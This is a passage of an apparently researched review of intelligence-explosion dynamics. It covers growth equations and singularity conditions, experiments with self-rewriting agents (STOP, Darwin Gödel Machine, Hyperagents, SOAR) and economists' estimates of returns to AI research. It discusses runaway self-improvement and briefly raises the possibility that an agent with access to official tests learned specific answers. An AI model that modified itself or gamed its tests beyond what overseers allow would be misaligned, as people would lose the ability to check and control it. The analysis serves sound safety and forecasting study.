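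Naam's follow-up post starts from a different assumption, that a designer of intelligence 1 can create one of intelligence 2. A blog reader, Paul Baumbart, plotted what happens next under various levels of difficulty. With quadratic difficulty, a designer of intelligence *I* produces one of intelligence 2√*I*, and the levels converge on 4. This holds if each AI designs its successor from scratch. If it builds on its own design instead, it has to supply only the difference in work between the two levels:

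| Generation | From scratch | Building on the last design |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.83 | 3.16 |
| 3 | 3.36 | 4.41 |
| 4 | 3.67 | 5.72 |
| 5 | 3.83 | 7.06 |
| Later | approaches 4 | rises by about 1.5 per generation |

Even a designer that starts from scratch is stuck at intelligence 4 only because every generation has the same amount of time. If an AI of intelligence 4 had four units of time instead of one, it could design an AI of intelligence 8, which could design one of intelligence 16 in eight units, and so on. Intelligence would then rise without limit, by an average of one per unit of time.

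In Jones's terms, quadratic difficulty means *β* = 2 and work proportional to intelligence means *λ* = 1, so *r* = 0 and growth is linear. Naam is right that his assumption rules out a runaway, but he is wrong that progress must converge. If difficulty grew as *N*^1.5, *r* would be ½ and growth would be quadratic.

Naam's conclusion also depends on how steeply difficulty rises, which he has not measured. Hertling (2014), in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, replied that the question resembles the Drake equation, which estimates the number of alien civilisations by combining several factors that nobody knows precisely. The threshold has the same problem, because *r* depends on the difference between two uncertain numbers.

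### Faster than exponential without a singularity

In the standard equation, every process that grows faster than exponentially also reaches infinity at a finite date. Ord shows that this is a special feature of using a power of *A*. For a general rule d*A*/d*t* = *f*(*A*), a small rise of d*A* takes a time of d*A*/*f*(*A*). Adding up these times from the starting level *A*₀ gives the date of the singularity:

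*t** = ∫ d*A*/*f*(*A*), from *A*₀ to infinity

If *f* stays positive and this total is finite, there is a singularity, which Ord calls the blow-up condition. If *f*(*A*) = *A*² and *A* starts at 1, the total is 1. If *f*(*A*) = *A* log *A*, the total is infinite, so *A* never reaches infinity, although it grows as an exponential of an exponential. Starting from about 2.7, *A* reaches about 15 after one unit of time, 1,600 after two, 530 million after three and 5 × 10²³ after four.

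This kind of growth could occur if *A* were the number of AI researchers and they learned from each other, so that each one's contribution rose with the logarithm of their number. Ord describes the range of such cases as narrow because the process would leave it if difficulty rose even slightly.

The range becomes much wider once the model includes the time each round takes. An AI that trains a successor has to wait for the training to finish before the successor can contribute. Ord calls the time for one full round the generation time. If the generation time never falls below some minimum above zero, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so there is no singularity in that case, however fast the gains grow.

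The last row of this section's first table, in which each step takes twice the work and makes the system four times as fast, illustrates the difference:

- If the system's speed rises continuously as it works, its speed becomes infinite after one day.
- If its speed changes only at the end of each step, it becomes infinite after two days.
- If it can update only once a day, it never becomes infinite. From one day to the next, the speed goes from 1 to 4, 36, 1,764 and then about 3.3 million.

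Ord proves that a loop with separate generations has a singularity if and only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to infinity.

Suppose successive generations take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ units of time, and so on. Their total time grows without limit, passing ten units at the 12,367th generation, so there is no singularity even if every generation multiplies *A* by 2^*A*. If the generation times shrink as 1/*n*^1.01 instead, their total is finite, and there is a singularity even if the gains shrink as 1/*n*, because those gains still add up to infinity.

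Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, gave an early example in 1985. If computers that do their own research double in speed after two years, the next doubling takes one year and the one after that takes six months, so they reach infinite speed after four years. In practice they would still have to manufacture each new generation of chips, which takes time that faster thinking can't reduce to zero.

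People might be unable to keep up even without a singularity. In the example with daily updates, the speed passes 10 trillion times the starting level at the fifth update. If each update took six months instead of a day, the same growth would take two and a half years. The time each update takes therefore greatly affects how much warning people get.

The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, shows the same effect. With a *k* of 1.0006, its output doubled only every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came from slower decays. Yudkowsky notes that if all the neutrons had been immediate, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*.

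Ord's examples of generation times in AI range from decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines, to months for better ways of training a model, to seconds for changes to the software around the model. The fastest loops improve only a small part of the system, so he expects them to run out of gains quickly unless the slower ones also advance. He suggests that governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times.

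We can't determine whether a singularity will occur by measuring *r* over a limited period, because both the blow-up condition and the conditions on generations depend on the entire future course of growth. Growth could later speed up or slow down enough to change the outcome. Ord still counts a measured *r* above 1 as some evidence for an explosion, and a value below 1 as some evidence against.

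### What a ceiling changes

Every real system has some limit. Ord lists several, including the best possible neural network, the best possible silicon chip and the information in the available training data. An explosion could stop at any of these, well short of the most intelligent system that physics allows.

A finite ceiling ends the acceleration but doesn't prevent it. Suppose a system improves at 10 per cent a year at first, with *r* = 1.5, and a braking factor reduces its progress as it nears a ceiling *K*:

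d*A*/d*t* = 0.1 × *A*^1.5 × (1 − *A*/*K*)

The percentage growth rate rises until *A* reaches a third of the ceiling, and then falls. If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, the doubling time shrinks from about seven years to less than a week before it starts to lengthen. If the ceiling is only ten times the starting level, the growth rate peaks at about 12 per cent a year. Anyone who argues that finite limits will keep progress slow therefore has to show that the limits are close.

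A passage quoted in *The AI explosion might never happen* describes the same sequence for software. If returns are high enough, the doublings come faster and faster on fixed hardware. At some point before infinity, the returns get worse and the doublings slow down.

The minimum generation time may take effect before the ceiling does. In the scenario Ord considers plausible, progress starts as an exponential at the speed of human research. As AI takes over more of the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate climbs, so progress is faster than exponential. This lasts only until the generation time reaches its minimum. If each generation still improves the system by the same percentage, growth then settles into a new, much faster exponential, and levels off later as the system nears the ceiling.

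## What have self-improving search programs achieved in experiments?

Experiments with programs that rewrite themselves can measure, on a small scale, how much each improvement speeds up the search for the next one. Most of these programs leave the language model unchanged and search for a better scaffold, the code that prompts the model, gives it tools and processes its answers.

A rising score is weak evidence that a system is getting better at improving itself, because any search that keeps its best candidate produces one. A better test is to compare the system with the same search run by a fixed improver. If the fixed improver does just as well, the system has become better at its task but not at improving itself.

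### STOP: a scaffold that rewrites itself

In *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023) began with a short Python program, the improver, which takes another program, prompts a language model for several better versions and returns the one that scores highest. They then ran the improver on its own code, ran the resulting version on itself, and repeated this for a few rounds. They scored each improver by the average quality of the solutions it found for a test problem, so the search favoured programs that were good at improving other programs.

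The test task was to predict the labels of new ten-bit strings from examples, some of which were mislabeled. Each string's label depends on whether an unknown subset of its bits contains an odd or even number of 1s. With GPT-4 as the language model, the average score over five runs rose during the first three rounds, but it fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Scores can keep falling in this kind of loop because each version of the program, even a bad one, is used to write the next.

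Zelikman and colleagues then took an improver from the fourth round and tried it on five other problems:

| Problem | Score with the original improver | Score with the improved one |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfiability (3-SAT) | 21.2% | 75.1% |
| Bit strings without wrong labels | 59.3% | 81.7% |
| Splitting a network to cut the most links | 58.7% | 74.2% |
| A string puzzle from a programming contest | 44.3% | 56.7% |
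| Assigning facilities to locations | 20.6% | 22.1% |

This is some evidence that the improved version is better at improving solutions, since both versions used the same model and started from the same solutions. But the original generates one batch of candidates, while the improved version works in rounds and keeps its three best solutions, so part of its advantage may come from using more model calls. On the original problem, a simple hand-written program that repeatedly prompted the model for improvements until its allowance ran out scored 64.2 per cent, compared with 57.7 per cent for a single attempt that ran without errors.

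### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) applies the idea to a coding agent. The first agent is a language model with two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each iteration, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, and the parent changes its own code. The system tests the result on 10 programming tasks, and tests the more promising agents on up to 200. Every version that can still edit code joins the archive. The language model and the rule for choosing parents stay fixed. The rule favours high-scoring agents with few offspring.

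A run has 80 iterations and so produces 80 candidates. On SWE-bench, a set of real issues from Python software projects, the best score rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also ran versions with one part of the system removed. The Polyglot scores in this table come from a subset of 50 tasks:

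| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot subset |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent writes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| The best agent is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| No archive, only the latest agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The frozen improver (third row) achieved 19 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, so about 60 per cent of the improvement did not require self-improvement. The archive mattered more, since the system hardly progressed without it.

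The shape of the curves is better evidence for self-improvement. The frozen improver made most of its gains early, then its scores leveled off, while the full system was still reaching new best scores late in the SWE-bench run. At iteration 56 the full system produced an agent that scored worse than its parent, but one of that agent's descendants later beat every earlier version.

The improved agents were also less likely to lose the ability to edit code when they modified themselves. In the full system, 51.3 per cent of new agents kept this ability, compared with 32.5 per cent when the improver was frozen. Over 80 iterations, that is about 41 working agents instead of 26.

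Although both versions ran for the same number of iterations, the full SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 and the frozen one about $10,000. Agents that fail the first tests aren't tested further, so a system that produces more working agents costs more to test. The frozen improver gained 19 points per $10,000 and the full system about 14, but this calculation favors the cheaper run because early points are easier to gain. A fair test would give the frozen improver another $12,000. Its curve suggests it would still have finished behind, but the published comparison isn't enough to confirm this.

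Some of the gain also came from using more computation on each task. One change the system found was to make several attempts at a task and have another model choose the best, which is repeated sampling with an imperfect verifier. Other changes reduced the work needed, such as a tool that edits part of a file instead of replacing all of it.

The model that suggested changes had access to the official tests for tasks the agent had failed, so the agents might have learned specific answers. Zhang and colleagues found no sign of this when they inspected the code. The agent from the SWE-bench run also scored 28.9 per cent on Polyglot, twice the starting agent's score, without having trained on that benchmark.

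The benefits didn't always carry over to other models. The SWE-bench scaffold raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score from 19.0 to 59.5 per cent, but the Polyglot scaffold, found with o3-mini, raised Claude's score only from 35.6 to 36.8 per cent. The search held the model fixed, yet switching from o3-mini to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the original scaffold improved the Polyglot score more than 80 iterations of self-improvement did.

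### Hyperagents and the transfer of an improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine assumes that an agent that gets better at coding also gets better at rewriting itself. The equivalent assumption is not plausible for most other tasks, though it is for coding. *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) therefore divides each agent into a part that does the task and a part that makes improvements, and lets the second part rewrite both. The language model, the tests and the rule for choosing parents stayed fixed. On Polyglot, the new system's score rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent, about the same gain as the Darwin Gödel Machine's.

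They then ran it on two tasks at once. One was to predict whether AI conferences had accepted particular papers, and the other was to write reward functions for training a simulated four-legged robot. A run had 100 iterations and used about 84 million tokens. These are the median test scores from five runs:

| Version | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0 | 0.060 |
| Full system | 0.710 | 0.372 |
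| Frozen improver | 0 | 0.213 |
| No archive | 0 | 0.116 |

The starting agent scored zero on paper review because it gave its answers in the wrong format. One later version was right about half the time by accepting nearly every paper, so the rise from 0 to 0.5 required no judgement about papers. The frozen improver's zero mostly shows that it never fixed the format. The robot task is a better comparison because the starting agent sometimes succeeded at it. On that task, the frozen improver achieved about half of the full system's gain.

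Progress could also stall late in a run. In one run, the agent's notes recorded 63 per cent accuracy on paper review at generation 55, 61 per cent at generation 64 and 52 per cent at generation 66. The last drop came from a change that made the agent accept 94 per cent of papers.

The most direct test of better improving used a third task, grading solutions to Olympiad maths problems. Zhang and colleagues took agents from the earlier runs on papers and robots, froze their improvers, and gave each one 50 iterations to produce better graders. They measured the gain of the best grader over the starting one. To find out which part of the agent was responsible, they also transferred the two parts separately:

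| Part taken from the earlier runs | Gains in the five runs | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0, 0, 0, 0.01, 0.13 | 0 |
| Task part only | 0, 0, 0.10, 0.19, 0.56 | 0.10 |
| Improver only | 0.55, 0.57, 0.62, 0.63, 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.54, 0.60, 0.63, 0.63, 0.63 | 0.63 |

Every transferred improver did far better than any of the originals, with the same model, the same starting grader and the same number of iterations. During the earlier runs, the improvers had learned to record scores across generations and note which changes had worked. Both techniques apply beyond papers and robots, which probably explains why they helped with maths.

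But the starting grader also scored zero because of its output format. An improver that has learned to check for this kind of fault can raise the score a lot with one repair. The experiment doesn't show how much of the 0.62 came from that repair and how much from better grading.

Longer runs suggest that the transferred improver mainly had a head start. When both improvers could rewrite themselves for 200 iterations, agents that began with the original reached 0.61 and those that began with the transferred one reached 0.64, which was not a statistically significant difference. The frozen transferred improver had already reached 0.63 after 50 iterations, so another 150 iterations with self-modification allowed added only 0.01.

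The task may explain part of this flattening. A human-designed grader scored 0.67 on the same test, so there may have been little left to gain with that model. Starting from that grader, the system raised accuracy on the full benchmark from 56.1 to 60.1 per cent. Because this run began with a working grader, repeating it with the original improver would be a much better test than starting from zero.

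In another experiment, the system could also rewrite its rule for choosing parents, which started as random choice. The average score on the paper and robot tasks was 0.428 with random choice throughout, 0.491 with the rule the system wrote, and 0.532 with the rule people wrote. None of these differences was significant. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

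### SOAR: retraining the model on its own attempts

A search over scaffolds can't exceed the limits of its language model, but search can also produce data for training the model. Pourcel, Colas and Oudeyer (2025), in *Self-Improving Language Models for Evolutionary Program Synthesis*, used it this way in a system called SOAR. They used puzzles from ARC-AGI, each of which illustrates a hidden rule with a few pairs of coloured grids. The system has to write a Python program that applies the rule to a new grid.

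For each puzzle, the model writes 3,000 programs. It then makes 3,000 attempts to repair the most promising ones, using the errors they produced. The system submits the two answers with the most support, giving more weight to programs that fit more of the examples. Without changing the model, this search raised the share of test puzzles solved from 1–2 per cent to 14–26 per cent, depending on the model's size, though more sampling brought diminishing returns.

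Pourcel and colleagues then trained the model on its own attempts. Few of these were correct, but a program that fails one puzzle is a correct solution to a different puzzle whose answers are the program's outputs. Every failure can therefore become a valid training example. The 400 training puzzles yielded 2.4 million such examples, and the system used at most 50 per puzzle.

The retrained model carried out the next search, which supplied new training data. After four rounds, the models solved another 10 to 19 per cent of the test puzzles, an average gain of 2.5 to 5 percentage points per round. Training on the test puzzles without their answers added 3 to 5 points. The best final result was 52 per cent.

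SOAR improves the generator, because the retrained model solves more puzzles than the frozen model with the same number of attempts. But SOAR also uses more computation. There are as many training puzzles as test puzzles, so if each of the four training rounds repeats the full search, together they use enough computation for another 24,000 attempts at each test puzzle, not counting the training itself. An equal-compute comparison should therefore give the frozen model 30,000 attempts per puzzle instead of 6,000. The extra attempts might not help much if the gains from more attempts are flattening, but without that run we can't tell how much of SOAR's advantage would remain.

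Training happens only once, though, so like other ways of improving a search method, it can use more computation than it saves on 400 puzzles but less than it saves on 40,000.

### AlphaEvolve: a large gain in a small part

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) applied program search to the company's own AI infrastructure. Gemini models propose changes to a program, automatic tests score the results, and the best programs become the starting points for further changes. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, cites it as a system whose discoveries feed back into AI development.

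One discovery gave an average speedup of 23 per cent to a kernel, a low-level routine that multiplies matrices during Gemini's training. This cut Gemini's total training time by only 1 per cent.

Amdahl's law explains the difference. A routine that runs 1.23 times as fast takes about 19 per cent less time. If this saves 1 per cent of the total running time, the routine must have accounted for about 5 per cent of it, so even an infinitely fast version could have saved no more than about 5 per cent.

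AlphaEvolve is also slow to benefit from the training improvements it finds. Faster training doesn't speed up the current search, because AlphaEvolve uses models that Google has already trained. It helps only when AlphaEvolve starts using a later Gemini model. If AlphaEvolve found one saving of 1 per cent in training time for each new generation of Gemini, halving the training time would take 69 generations. AlphaEvolve can work on many routines at once, so training time could fall much faster than this.

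### Better training code from one model to the next

AutoResearch (2026), by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, searches over the code that trains a small language model. A coding agent edits the code, runs a short training session and keeps the edit if the trained model makes better predictions. This is small-scale AI research, but it isn't strictly recursive, because the agent runs on a separate, much larger model that stays the same throughout. The process would be recursive only if the discoveries also improved that larger model.

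Anthropic gives its models a similar task, making a piece of training code run faster. Its May 2025 model made the code run about 3 times as fast, and its April 2026 model about 52 times as fast. The later speed-up is about 17 times the earlier one, which corresponds to the speed-up doubling roughly every 2.7 months.

The two figures compare different models on the same task, so they aren't a record of compounding self-improvement. The second model didn't build on the code the first had written, and between the two, Anthropic's staff had trained new models with more research and computing power. The comparison shows that newer models are much better at this kind of search, but not how much of that progress came from the earlier models' own work.

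Nor does a 52-fold speed-up of one program make AI development 52 times faster, because training is only one part of the work.

### How to tell better improving from improvement

AlphaEvolve and AutoResearch show that a fixed improver can produce improvements. SOAR shows that a search can improve its own generator. Only STOP, the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents compare an improver with a version that the loop has rewritten, and in all three the rewritten version did better. The size of the advantage is uncertain, because none of these comparisons had both equal spending and a starting program that already worked.

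A better experiment would freeze the original improver and a later one, give both the same working program and the same total computing budget, and compare the gains. The budget has to include testing, as the costs of the Darwin Gödel Machine show. Both improvers need to start from the same program because, within a single run, the later one usually faces harder steps than the original did.

Some systems estimate how good an agent is at improving. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which rates an agent by the performance of all its descendants. Zhang and colleagues used a similar score to choose which hyperagents to transfer. They averaged the descendants' gains over the agent, multiplying each gain by 0.6 for every generation from the agent to the descendant. A 10-point gain therefore counts as 6 points for a child and 3.6 for a grandchild. Such scores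 are useful for deciding where to search next, but they are available only after the system has built and tested the descendants, and they favour agents that start from a low level.

Comparing two improvers can show that one is better, but not whether the gains compound. Testing that requires several improvers, such as those from iterations 0, 50, 100 and 150 of one run, all frozen and tested on the same task. Gains of 2, 4, 5 and 5.5 points would mean the system was still getting better at improving, but by less each time, while gains of 2, 4, 8 and 16 points would mean the improvement was compounding, at least in that unit and over that range.

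This test is feasible. Based on the token counts reported for Hyperagents, 50 iterations of the maths task take roughly 22 million tokens, so testing four improvers five times each would take about 440 million. The five full runs on papers and robots used nearly as many.

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) is more sceptical. It adopts Yampolskiy's distinction between weak self-improvement, which raises performance within a fixed method, and strong self-improvement, in which the ability to improve also improves. Based on a literature review rather than new experiments, it concludes that no deployed system has convincingly achieved the strong kind and that current loops soon level off. The transferred hyperagents are a partial exception because their improvers did become better at producing improvements, but no experiment has demonstrated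 a loop in which this keeps happening.

Every system discussed here also depends on a test that people chose and that it can't change. Chen and colleagues find the same in nearly all the papers they surveyed, and report that self-improvement works best where the test is most reliable, as in code and mathematics. They add that the most advanced loops may be running inside AI companies, where outsiders can see only what the companies publish.

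## Are the returns to AI research high enough for progress to sustain its own acceleration?

Instead of experimenting on individual programs, economists have estimated the returns from the record of AI research as a whole.

The returns to AI research can be estimated by comparing the growth rates of software efficiency and research staff. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects evidence on both. Between 2012 and 2023, the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance halved about every 8.4 months, so software efficiency doubled that often. Staff at the leading AI companies has doubled about every 9.7 months since late 2022. These rates imply about 1.15 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of staff (9.7 / 8.4).

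This returns ratio is an estimate of *λ*/*β* in Jones's growth equation. If AI did all the research, a ratio above 1 would make each doubling of efficiency come faster than the last, and a ratio below 1 would make each come more slowly. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson call the ratio *r* in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). This *r* differs from the exponent *r* used earlier, but the two pass 1 at the same point.

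The 95 per cent interval for the halving time is 4.5 to 14.3 months, which puts the ratio between 0.7 and 2.2 before counting any uncertainty about research effort.

### Harder ideas can still have high returns

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that research productivity has fallen in many fields. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues interpret this to mean that steady growth in fields from agriculture to semiconductors needs ever more research effort.

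This shows that *β* is above zero, but not that the returns ratio is below 1. Over roughly four decades, chip density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled about four times, so the ratio was around 5. In the US economy as a whole, productivity grew more slowly than research effort, so the ratio was below 1.

Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated the ratio for several kinds of software in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Ho and Parker Whitfill added estimates for vision and language models in 2025. The table gives the figures as Forethought and Tadepalli report them:

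| Software | Returns ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Chess engines | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of training data) | 1.6 | – |
| Satisfiability solvers | 3.5 | – |
| Computer vision, 2025 estimate | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models, 2025 estimate | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but only the range for language models excludes 1, and it does so narrowly. The vision figures describe training efficiency, whereas the size of an AI workforce depends on how efficiently a trained model runs. The number of people in a field is also a crude measure of effort, because it doesn't account for changes in their ability.

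We can estimate only the ratio of *λ* to *β* from steady growth. To estimate them separately, we would have to observe a sudden change in research effort, because *λ* determines the immediate response and *β* matters only as discoveries accumulate. The ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but not how sharply. Suppose it is 3 and the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If researchers never duplicate each other's work (*λ* = 1), each doubling takes 63 per cent as long as the last, and infinitely many doublings would take 2.7 months in total. If *λ* is 0.5, each takes 79 per cent as long, and the total is 4.8 months.

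Progress could be fast even with a ratio below 1. At a ratio of 0.7, each doubling takes 35 per cent longer than the last. If the first doubling takes a month, Forethought calculates that software would improve about 30-fold in a bit under a year.

### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

AI researchers need computers to test their ideas, and the supply of computers grew along with the number of researchers. A software intelligence explosion would have to continue on fixed hardware. If extra researchers are of little use without extra experiments, a ratio calculated from staff numbers overstates the returns to research.

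Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily research labour can replace compute. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which a company raises its compute per researcher when compute becomes 1 per cent cheaper relative to wages. If the elasticity is above 1, more labour can make up for fixed compute, and the usual condition on *λ* and *β* applies. If it is below 1, fixed compute limits research output, however many AI researchers are added. Progress could then accelerate only if *β* were negative, meaning that ideas got easier to find. But in that case a fixed number of human researchers could also cause an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

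Their data cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with 27 observations, each for one company in one year. When they measured compute in arithmetic operations, the elasticity was 2.58. When they measured it by how many experiments a company could run at the scale of its latest models, the elasticity was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more experiments.

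The same history can support both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by giving each researcher 100 times as much of it. The company has shifted heavily towards the cheaper input, and the elasticity is 2. But suppose the latest models also need 100 times as much compute to train. Each full-scale experiment then costs ten times as much relative to wages, but each researcher still runs as many as before, so the elasticity is 0.

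The disagreement is therefore about whether new ideas need testing at full scale. Forethought points out that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs, so researchers could run more experiments on the same chips. Whitfill and Wu reply, in effect, that better algorithms also raise the standard for a full-scale test, because they make the latest model and the experiment more powerful in the same proportion. The same chips can then run only as many full-scale experiments as before. AI researchers could avoid this limit by learning more from small experiments. If results at a thousandth of full scale were reliable, a company could run 1,000 informative tests with the compute needed for one full-scale test. For progress to keep accelerating this way, the researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating from small experiments.

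The data are too weak to decide between the two measures. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year. This assumption holds the number of full-scale experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. The first estimate is also fragile, because it falls from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold, when compute prices are calculated differently. Whitfill and Wu call that result qualitatively similar, but it could reverse the conclusion.

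### Efficiency and capability

Counting researchers also assumes that enough weak ones can replace a strong one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Under the standard model, enough first-year computer-science students would together do better AI research than Radford.

Tadepalli instead divides research into many tasks, all of which must be done. Software progress then raises both capability, the share of tasks AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of work a given computer does on those tasks.

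An explosion requires AI both to learn new tasks and to become cheaper to run. If AI could do half the tasks, even an unlimited supply of AI labour would raise research output only about sixfold under Tadepalli's central assumptions, because people would still have to do the other half. If AI learned new tasks without becoming cheaper to run, a fixed number of AI workers would have to cover more and more work. In the long run, the lower of the two returns determines whether progress accelerates.

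Efficiency returns are again a ratio of growth rates, in this case the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of research staff. Tadepalli combines four estimates of efficiency progress into a logarithmic growth rate of 0.92 a year, or about 2.5-fold. Research staff grew at a rate of 0.86, or about 2.4-fold, so the ratio is 1.07.

To estimate capability returns, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 per cent of that growth to software. Based on how long people take to complete METR's test tasks, Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the remaining human-only work. The resulting ratio is 3.45.

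Tadepalli then varied all the inputs at random in 200,000 simulations:

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

Tadepalli warns that the 49 per cent figure is not the probability of an explosion, because it depends on the ranges chosen for the inputs. The finding that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck is more robust, since efficiency returns were the lower of the two in 80 per cent of simulations. But the capability estimate is based on little data, because the fit to long tasks uses only 15 tasks of more than four hours, the longest of which took people 18.5 hours.

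Almost half the uncertainty about the outcome comes from one input, the rate of efficiency progress. Tadepalli's preferred source implies that the compute needed to run a model at a given level of performance falls by a factor of 3.2 a year. Using that source alone would give efficiency returns of 1.36. The lowest rate implied by the four sources is 9 per cent a year, which would give returns of 0.10.

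That low figure comes from Hans Gundlach and colleagues, who retrained older designs with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023, but all but a factor of about 2.6 came from changes whose benefit depends on training scale. If computing power stopped growing, gains of this kind could run out. But Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers may have found methods that suit large scales because they expected to have more compute each year. With fixed hardware, they would have reason to look for methods that make better use of small training runs.

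Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments. If full-scale experiments are essential, an explosion on fixed hardware is much less likely than the simulations imply. The model also doesn't separately account for AI that chooses research directions better than any person could. Such AI might make an explosion more likely.

### Is the loop strong enough now?

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether today's AI already adds enough to research for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Their calculation has three steps:

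1. Software efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year, so the returns ratio is about 1.
2. Multiplying efficiency by 2.7 adds about 6.5 points to the index.
3. To sustain the acceleration, those 6.5 points must multiply research effort by about 2.7 as well, which works out at roughly 15 per cent per point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear gain in engineers' productivity from AI. Anthropic's staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly tenfold gain.

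Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4-fold to twofold. Labour is also only one part of research, so a gain in staff productivity raises total research effort by less.

But an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase in the return. If the whole fourfold gain had come with the last ten points, the return over those points would have been 15 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues expect the return to be rising, and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

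The threshold is just as uncertain. In another estimate by Ho, from 2026, efficiency improves tenfold a year instead of threefold. With research effort still tripling each year, the returns ratio would be 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7 per cent per point, below the 9 per cent already observed. But OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort is now growing faster than threefold a year, the returns ratio is lower and the threshold is higher.

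### Why the models give different answers

The two calibrations reach different conclusions, although both put the returns to software research close to 1, because they differ in how much research a gain in efficiency produces. On Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a 1 per cent gain in efficiency currently raises research effort by about 0.6 per cent (6.5 × 0.09). Tadepalli's condition concerns the long run. If AI capability has grown fast enough by then, AI does most of the work, and a 1 per cent gain in efficiency raises research effort by about 1 per cent. The feedback loop could therefore be too weak to sustain acceleration today but become strong enough as AI takes over more tasks.

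*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) reaches a stronger conclusion because its model includes more of the economy. In the model, research in one sector makes research in others more productive, and higher output funds further research. A simulation fitted to trends in AI progress reaches a singularity within six years, assuming full automation of software research and 5 per cent automation in other sectors.

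This result can hold even if the software loop alone can't sustain acceleration. The extra feedback can make up for weak returns in software, but part of it takes longer because companies have to build factories and data centres. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if the automation of tasks advances fast enough. The simulation starts with software research fully automated, so it can't show whether or when that will happen.

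### Duplication among many agents

Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* describes the conventional argument, in which better algorithms let more AI researchers run on the same computers. This means applying the historical returns to a far larger workforce. Forethought estimates that the compute used to train a leading model in 2025 could afterwards probably run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and expects that to reach many millions within a few years.

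The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues that friction and duplicated work grow with the number of agents. That would mean *λ* in Jones's equation falls as the workforce expands. If *λ* halved from its historical value and *β* stayed the same, the returns ratio for language models would drop from 1.89 to 0.95. Ord estimates that sixteen agents work only about four times as fast as one, which corresponds to a *λ* of ½, but nobody knows the historical value for human AI researchers, so we can't tell whether ½ is a decline. Lambert's objection also applies less to progress that improves each agent than to progress that only makes more agents affordable.

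METR has measured how the returns to one agent's search fall as spending rises. The agent's task was to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agent found its first improvements cheaply, but its gains roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars. Human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed, and its returns fell much more slowly. This supports the view that agents quickly use up the easy improvements, although the agent's results come from a single run on one task.

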